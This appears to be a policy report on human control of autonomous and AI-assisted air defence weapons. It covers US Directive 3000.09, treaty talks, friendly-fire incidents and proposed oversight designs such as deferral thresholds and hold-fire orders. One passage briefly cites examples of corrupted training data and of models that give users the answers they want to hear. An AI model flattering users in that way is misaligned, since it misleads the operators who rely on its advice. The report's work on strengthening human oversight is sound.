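US Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy, and sets out when an air defence system may fire without a person approving each shot. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, signed a revised edition in January 2023. The directive binds only the US armed forces. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing whether to adopt international rules.

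### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US Defense Department policy requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. A Congressional Research Service primer, excerpted in Danzin's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, explains that the judgement can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer who switches a battery to automatic mode during a missile raid may therefore have exercised that judgement before any particular track appears.

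The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. By these definitions, Patriot is semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode and human-supervised autonomous in automatic mode.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts human-supervised air defence systems that select and engage targets other than humans in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on crewed installations and platforms. These systems go through the ordinary approval process for new weapons. Time-critical attacks leave little time to respond, and saturation attacks involve more targets than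 the defence can easily handle.

According to DefenseScoop (2023), the 2023 edition limits the exemption to "materiel targets", meaning equipment, and extends it to "onboard and/or networked defense" of crewed platforms. The word "networked" matters for a ship that fires using another ship's radar data. Neither version of the clause mentions aircraft with people aboard. A crewed bomber is equipment, so a literal reading might permit automatic fire at it. A nationwide shield such as Golden Dome may also fall outside the exemption, because cities are neither installations nor platforms in the usual sense.

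The exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so it cannot prevent a mistaken label like the one Patriot's rule-based software gave the Tornado in 2003.

Protection against such errors has to come from the directive's testing and training requirements, which also apply to exempt systems. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. It must complete an engagement within the time its commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. The 2012 edition required these measures to "ensure" such performance, while the 2023 edition requires "sufficient confidence" in it. The Department of Defense reported that a Pentagon official nevertheless called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

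The 2012 edition also requires new tests after any change to a system that has completed its initial operational test, to show that its critical safety features still work. This would be demanding for a learned model that engineers retrain between flights. Displays must be understandable to trained operators and give "traceable feedback on system status". Such feedback should reveal faults like the one on the Gettysburg, where sailors on watch did not know that their IFF was not working. The services must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and make sure they understand its limits.

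### An update that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 edition is the latest public version, though an unreleased revision may exist.

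A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, concerned that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit the judgement of commanders and operators. Among other questions, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from AI-enabled systems.

In April the US armed forces revised their targeting doctrine, which now envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That assurance goes further than the directive, but it is a press statement, and the official did not define "critical".

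In September Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should review such weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If officials do not count retraining a classifier as a material change, the retrained classifier could behave differently without undergoing a new safety review.

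### Is a decision aid a weapon?

The 2023 edition does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves out software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They say officials have paid little attention to such aids because officials assume that a person who makes the final decision is exercising independent judgement. But the aid has already determined which options that person sees, and the person may not have time to check them. An error can therefore lead to an attack even though a human is formally in control.

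The memo mainly concerns planned strikes. Its technical examples, such as corrupted training data and models that give users the answers they want to hear, come from experiments with advanced AI models, but its general argument still applies to air defence. In the earlier example, every plan on the ranked list involved firing at the same friendly jet. An operator who picked one would formally have selected the target, so the weapon would count as semi-autonomous.

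In air defence, the extent of the gap depends on where the software is installed. The directive covers the classification software inside Patriot because it is part of a weapon, but it may not cover a separate planning tool, like those in the Air Force's DASH experiments. Different rules could therefore apply to the same learned classifier depending on whether engineers install it in the battery or in the network used to advise the battery.

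Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover these aids. They propose naming one person as accountable for each engagement, keeping readable records of the software's reasoning, and reviewing the aids' legality as a "means or method of warfare". They would also require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. That is reasonable for a strike that analysts plan over several hours, but with a ballistic missile 90 seconds away, operators would either check the target only as a formality or fire too late. The records and legal reviews would take none of the crew's time.

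Opponents of new rules can answer that existing duties already cover the aids. Whoever orders an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, regardless of any software advice. The directive also makes those who authorise or operate a weapon responsible for using it with "appropriate care". An article in War on the Rocks argues that talk of a human "loop" implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and favours emphasising people's accountable role in authorising force. Acquisition testing can also cover advisory software, as when Pentagon testers examined the IBCS command network and reported its false tracks.

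This reply shows that existing law applies to the aids, but the duties it relies on have not reliably prevented accidents. The Army had found Patriot's misclassifications in tests before 2003 but had neither fully corrected them nor told crews about them. Holding a commander responsible after an accident may make others more careful, but commanders cannot correct an error if their displays give no sign of it.

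A GAO survey published in October 2026 also raises doubts about how well the Pentagon follows its own guidance on AI. GAO questioned officials from ten of the more than 300 military AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. The principles also come from a non-binding memo, so the survey is weaker evidence about mandatory testing.

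The Pentagon could address most of the gap more narrowly by applying the directive's testing, display and training duties to any software that labels or ranks targets, without requiring a separate review of every target during an attack.

### The Red Cross, treaty supporters and voluntary principles

*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. In a 2021 position paper, the ICRC proposed limiting the targets of the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, and limiting the area, duration and scale of their use. It also suggested using them only where no civilians are present and requiring supervision that allows a person to intervene.

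This approach allows automatic defence against missiles, which carry no people. It is less clear whether software that fires at a crewed fighter "directly targets" the people inside. Airliners are not military objects, and keeping automatic fire away from civilians would rule it out in airspace that airliners are using, unless the system could reliably exclude them as targets. A learned classifier might fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons if nobody could predict how often it would err in new conditions.

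About 100 states want binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiating a treaty. Ukraine, which depends heavily on air defence against mass drone raids, was among the states that supported a treaty or would accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

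The United States, Russia and Israel oppose that approach, though they do not necessarily agree on an alternative. In a 2018 paper, the United States argued that automated identification and engagement can make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, while Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding political declaration on military AI, which asks states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision aids that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

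Humanitarian law mainly protects civilians and others who are not fighting, so a treaty based on it would protect airliners more than friendly military aircraft such as the Tornado. The directive is broader in this respect because it aims to reduce "unintended engagements" of any kind.

### Geneva, November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Before the review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

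The conference ran over into the early hours of 21 November. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had led to some formal sessions being cancelled, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before.

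The agreement creates no new restrictions, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes. Some observers suggest negotiating outside the convention, where no single state could block a text. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines took that route, but the United States and Russia never joined the resulting treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise lack some of the countries that operate the largest air defences.

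### What the texts would ask of a crew

Most of these duties fall on people who act long before the crew sees a track.

| Text or proposal | Before an attack | In the seconds before a shot |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Test the system realistically and train the crew in its limits | Use appropriate care and follow the rules of engagement |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Name an accountable person and review the aid's legality | Review each recommended target carefully |
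| ICRC | Limit automatic fire by target, place and time | Supervise, and stop the weapon if necessary |
| NATO principles | Assign clear responsibility | Use appropriate judgement and care |
| UN mandate of November 2026 | No new duty yet | No new duty yet |

The directive did not exist when a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado. It would have required little more of the crew in the last seconds, since they had followed the rules of engagement. It could have helped earlier, by requiring the Army to tell crews about the misclassifications seen in its tests and requiring its testers to show that the software worked in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

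A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the downing of Flight 752, since by Iran's account the operator himself selected the target and fired. He is not known to have used a machine-learning model. Existing law already required him to take feasible precautions, but he did not have the authority to close the airspace, which would have been the most effective one.

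## Designs for oversight and the evidence for them

Telling operators to be careful achieves little if nothing they can see shows that a label is wrong. Engineers, psychologists and military researchers have proposed more specific measures. Armed forces already use some, and researchers have tested others in simulators, mostly with pilots or students. Several are still only proposals. Most of the accidents that prompted these measures involved fixed rules or human mistakes, so their value for supervising a learned model is partly inferred.

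### Showing what works and who saw what

The sailors on watch when the Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet did not know that the ship's IFF was failing. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had taken over from another shift while the jets were returning. Investigators quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

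With a status panel, operators would not have to rely on the handover between shifts for this knowledge. The panel would show whether each data link and identification function is working and when it last passed a check. Software could test IFF by challenging friendly aircraft whose positions the ship already has from another source. If only half of them reply, another track's failure to reply is weak evidence that it is a missile, as in the earlier example.

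Reading the panel would take a second or two, but alarms could burden the crew more. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account in which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. An alarm for every breakdown would sound about three times in a six-hour watch, and the crew might learn to ignore it. The panel could instead stay visible and interrupt the crew only when a recommended engagement depends on a failed function.

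No trial of such a panel with air defence crews appears to be public. Experiments have tested a related tool that listed significant changes in the course, speed and emissions of simulated aircraft. Students who only had to spot changes did so faster and more reliably with the list. But in a later experiment, where people also had to protect their ship, the tool made them more likely to miss changes. A status panel could also draw attention away from the tracks.

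The display could also show the source and age of each identity, for example "assumed hostile, ship A, no IFF reply, 70 seconds ago". This would help operators notice outdated or misattributed evidence, such as the transponder code that the Vincennes crew wrongly attached to Flight 655. CEC already shows the sources of a track's position. The TADMUS prototype listed evidence about a track's identity, but its tests did not measure the effect of that feature separately. The details take a few seconds to read, and a recent, well-documented identity can still be wrong.

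Software could use the same records to warn the crew when apparent agreement rests on one source, like the label passed between three ships in the earlier example. Nobody seems to have tested this with crews. The warning would miss less obvious connections, such as two classifiers trained on the same mislabelled tracks. It could also appear often enough to become a nuisance, because on Link 16 one unit normally reports each track for everyone. Developers could limit it to tracks close to an engagement.

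### Confidence and deferral

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence, updated continually. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

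This is good evidence for showing confidence case by case, but air defence crews get less feedback. A pilot can see whether a response to icing is working and change it, while a crew may learn that it chose the wrong target only after the interceptor hits. Confidence figures also take attention to interpret. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* reports early feedback from pilots on two prototypes for choosing where to divert a flight. The pilots refused to work out, during an emergency, how far to trust an aid. They wanted it to be guaranteed trustworthy, and seemed to prefer unobtrusive hints to a ranked list.

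The form of the advice also matters. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes a simulator experiment with 27 pilots, again on icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a "status" display and nine had a "command" display. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display. Showing an air-defence crew an assessment may therefore be safer than showing them an instruction to engage when the target is slow or crewed. However, the groups were small, and a crew facing a ballistic missile lacks the time to work out a response from an assessment.

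An aid can also *abstain*, giving no label when it is too uncertain, or *defer*, passing the decision to a person. The threshold depends on how much harm a referral does. Suppose that letting an attacker through does 10 units of harm and shooting a friend does 90, the ratio used earlier. A referral does *D* units of harm, including harm from the delay and the person's own mistakes. If *p* is the probability that the track is hostile, the expected harm is 90 × (1 − *p*) from firing and 10 × *p* from holding fire. The software should refer the track when *D* is smaller than both.

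| Cost of a referral, *D* | Recommend holding fire | Refer to a person | Recommend firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10% | 10% to 98.9% | Above 98.9% |
| 2 | Below 20% | 20% to 97.8% | Above 97.8% |
| 5 | Below 50% | 50% to 94.4% | Above 94.4% |
| 9 | Below 90% | Never | Above 90% |

In a quiet hour, a supervisor can review referred cases with little effect on other tracks. In a heavy raid, each referral takes the supervisor away from another track, so *D* rises and the range of cases worth referring shrinks until it disappears. A fixed threshold would therefore be wrong for much of the day.

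The evidence for deferral comes from other fields. It includes the fact-checking experiment described earlier and a 2023 study by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues. In that study, software that learned when to defer to clinicians reduced false positives by 25 per cent on recorded British mammograms, without missing more cancers. The study did not test the software on live patients or with clinicians who were under attack.

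Deferral does not prevent confident errors. In every row of the table, software that gives a friendly jet a 99 per cent chance of being hostile recommends firing at it. One cause of such errors is that many classifiers must choose from a fixed list of types. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) proposes a calculation that allows for types missing from the list, conflicting sources, and evidence that may belong to a different object. Its developers designed it for targeting beyond the horizon, and argue that operators need to see the uncertainty and ignorance in its results. An air defence aid could use "none of the known types" as a reason to defer, even when one label scores far above the others.

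A separate check built on different data would catch some of the errors that the main model makes with high confidence. It could, for example, compare every track labelled hostile with flight plans, recent take-offs and the positions that airliners broadcast. If the main model mislabels one airliner in 1,000 as hostile, and the check independently misses one in 20 of those errors, one airliner in 20,000 would stay mislabelled. If the check also wrongly flags 2 per cent of hostile tracks, about ten attackers in a raid of 500 would be sent to a person for review, and some of those might get through.

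Crews already compare tracks with flight plans and air corridors, but an automatic check on a learned model's labels is still mainly a proposal. Such a check would be limited by the quality of the data it compares the labels with. Flight 655 left 27 minutes late, and the flight plans for Flight 752 apparently never reached the launcher. Military aircraft often do not broadcast their positions.

### Limits on authority

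Commanders can allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles and require human approval for anything that may carry people. The US Army already has such a rule for Patriot. Jones and colleagues instead base the level of automation on the time available, which would give a fast crewed aircraft less protection than a slow drone.

Human approval may add little if the system has mislabelled the track. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an engagement on a misidentified track. A mislabelled aircraft can also end up in the category that the system engages without human approval. To prevent this, the system could require evidence that an aircraft cannot produce, such as a ballistic launch detected by satellite, before it treats a track as a ballistic missile. Real missiles without that evidence would then wait for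 human approval, and some could get through. This risk is hard to estimate because nobody has published a trial of the stricter rule.

A second limit would end a crew's authority to fire on its own when identification degrades. If IFF or the link to headquarters failed, the crew would need permission from someone with a better air picture before firing at a possible aircraft. The missile operator who shot down Flight 752 fired without permission, and such a rule could have prevented the shot if the launcher itself had enforced it.

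Automatic lapse could leave a unit defenceless when battle damage has cut its communications. The closest precedent, the Air Force's 2003 restriction on Patriot, carried a similar risk. Limiting the lapse to aircraft and slow drones, with an exception for self-defence, would leave the unit less exposed. But the crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was defending itself, so the exception would have allowed that shot. The rule is still a proposal and has no trial results.

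The third measure is a hold-fire order that any unit can issue and every unit receives. Armed forces already use such orders, but they often depend on the right officer giving them and the right people hearing them. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. According to Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have protected the second jet. It also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

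A digital order to hold fire could appear on every console beside the affected tracks, require an acknowledgement and expire after 60 seconds unless someone renewed it. A propeller-driven drone covers about 3 km in that time, and a subsonic cruise missile about 16 km. A mistaken order could therefore let an attacker through, and the risk grows with the number of people who can issue one. Limiting the order to one area, authenticating the sender and excluding confirmed ballistic missiles would reduce the risk. No public test shows how often crews would issue mistaken orders.

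### Preparing the crew to disagree

Operators could record their own judgement before the machine's advice appears, so that the advice doesn't shape their first look at the evidence. In a 2021 experiment on choosing food ingredients, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including asking for their decision first. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less.

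The measure does not remove the problem. Horowitz and Kahn's participants answered before they saw the advice, and many still switched to wrong answers. An operator may also defend a bad first judgement, as members of the Vincennes crew may have done after calling the airliner an F-14. The extra step also takes time. If it added ten seconds to each check, the three supervisors in the earlier example could complete only 24 checks instead of 36. The measure therefore suits slow tracks, and only if the display hides the software's label until the operator has answered.

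Training can include machine faults as well as enemy attacks. Without warning the crew, an instructor might label a friendly jet as hostile, freeze an IFF reply or misalign a simulated radar. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this kind of training with 24 people who supervised a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more carefully, although the training did not remove the risk completely.

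The Defense Science Board recommended surprises of this kind for Patriot crews. Hawley and colleagues warn in their 2006 report on training that a surprise can become routine once it enters the syllabus, so crews learn to recognise one particular fault instead of expecting unfamiliar ones. Instructors also cannot simulate a fault that nobody has discovered. The report cites research suggesting that people can manage imperfect automation if they know in advance how and why it fails. This gives armies a reason to tell crews about every misclassification found in testing.

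The main drawback is that training takes longer. Hawley and colleagues estimated that a US Patriot officer could qualify to control engagements after about eight months, compared with at least 31 months in Israel. American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months. Israeli operators also took periodic practical exams and lost their place on alert duty if they failed. The report does not compare error rates, so it cannot show how much the extra time improves safety.

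A *named challenger* would have the job of looking for evidence against an engagement and arguing it forcefully. This is one form of the "forceful backup" that U.S. Fleet Forces Command found lacking on the Gettysburg. Airlines have long trained crews to give such backup through crew resource management, a programme that teaches them to use all available people and information. Hawley and colleagues recommend something similar for air defence.

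Appointing someone as a challenger may not be enough. The second student in Skitka's experiment caught almost no additional errors. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who sincerely disagrees stimulates a group's thinking more than someone playing devil's advocate. Even so, an officer on the Vincennes warned that the aircraft might be civilian, and the crew still fired. A challenger would be more useful with a different source to consult, such as the list of friendly flights, and the authority to pause a shot at a slow target. Each pause would leave the crew less time for a second shot.

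### Tests, updates and records

Armies and navies need to test the crew and the software as one system and count how often they fire at friends or miss attackers, because a classifier's score on recorded tracks does not show what a crew will do with it. The Army's trials of Patriot software in 2006 and IBCS in 2016 both exposed faults this way. Such testing therefore has more support from actual use than most oversight measures, although neither trial tested a learned classifier.

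Measuring rare errors is slow. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews fire at fewer than one in 100 friendly aircraft with silent transponders, testers would need to present about 300 such aircraft and see crews fire at none of them. If each session contained only two, to keep the crew from expecting them, that would take 150 sessions. With fewer sessions, testers could still compare two displays or training methods, but they could not prove that either was safe.

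An update can undo what a crew has learned about the software. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate version of an AI aid can make the person and the aid perform worse together, because the new version makes mistakes on different cases. Suppose an old model mislabels 10 of 10,000 recorded airliners and its replacement mislabels 8, including 5 that the old model labelled correctly. The crew would have no experience of those 5 errors.

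Testers should therefore compare both versions on the same tracks and tell crews about the new errors. CSET also recommends recertifying units regularly. No one has yet shown how well the Pentagon's existing rule on retesting works for a learned model. Delaying an update can also be dangerous, as it was in 1991 when the correction to Patriot's clock came late. An urgent update could run beside the old version while testing continues, with disagreements between the two sent to a person.

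Near-miss reporting aims to find faults before anyone dies. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American aviation workers, and the regulator gives people who report some protection from penalties. CSET proposes a "responsible AI officer" in military units to collect reports about flaws and mistakes. Voluntary reports cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. They also help only if someone acts on them. After the Gettysburg shootdown, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the carrier group.

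The evidence from service is stronger for logs, which revealed that Flight 655 was climbing and that Patriot's clock was in error. For a learned model, logs would also need to record the version in use, its inputs and scores, what the display showed and when the operator acted. Annett and Giordano also propose auditable decision logs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to keep a language model's own account of its reasoning as well, but that account is less reliable evidence than the logged data. Logging takes none of the crew's time, but it cannot prevent the first mistaken shot.

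### A returning aircraft that cannot answer

In this invented case, an allied fighter is flying back to base at 14 km a minute. Its transponder has lost power, the cockpit shows no warning, and the aircraft has no data link. Ship A detects it 60 km away, gets no IFF reply and labels it "assumed hostile". Ship B repeats the label. A well-calibrated learned model gives a 96 per cent chance that the track is hostile. The crew wants to decide before the aircraft is 20 km away, which leaves just under three minutes.

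| Measure | Tried so far | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Status panel | Proposed | None, because IFF works for every other aircraft |
| Source and age of the identity | Partly in service; related displays tested in simulators | Might help, by showing that the label rests on silence |
| Single-source warning | Proposed | Discounts ship B's report but leaves ship A's mistake |
| Confidence display and deferral | Experiments outside air defence | Refers the track if *D* is 2, but recommends firing if *D* is 5 |
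| Automatic check against friendly flights | Manual checks in service; automatic version proposed | Stops the shot if the list is right and the crew heeds it |
| Human approval for possible aircraft | In service | Gives the crew a chance to stop, but no new evidence |
| Authority that lapses | Proposed | None, because the network is healthy |
| Hold-fire order from any unit | Ordinary orders in service; this version proposed | Stops the shot if someone recognises the aircraft in time |
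| Judgement before advice | Experiments | Probably none, because the operator sees the same silent track |
| Training with machine faults | Experiments; recommended for Patriot | Might prompt a radio call or a second check |
| Named challenger | Similar training in service in aviation | Helps only if the challenger consults another source |
| Joint tests, update checks, near-miss reports and logs | In service to varying degrees, mostly without learned models | None that night, though earlier reports might have led to a cockpit warning |

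The status panel could even do harm, because showing that the IFF system is healthy would make the fighter's silence look like stronger evidence that it is hostile. An automatic interlock would not help either, because the fighter in this case cannot send the reply that would block a shot. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial commentary, says that the Gettysburg's missile system challenges a target before any shot and will not fire after a valid reply in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode.

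The list of friendly flights offers the best chance of saving the pilot, since it shows one aircraft still in the air and due back from that direction. A supervisor who sees the mismatch could call the pilot, ask the air base or send another fighter to look, if one is close enough. But the list has to be current. On the Gettysburg, observers believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. If this crew wrongly believes the same and the pilot does not hear the radio, only a visual check or a decision to hold fire can save him. Holding fire would leave the ship exposed if the track were a missile.
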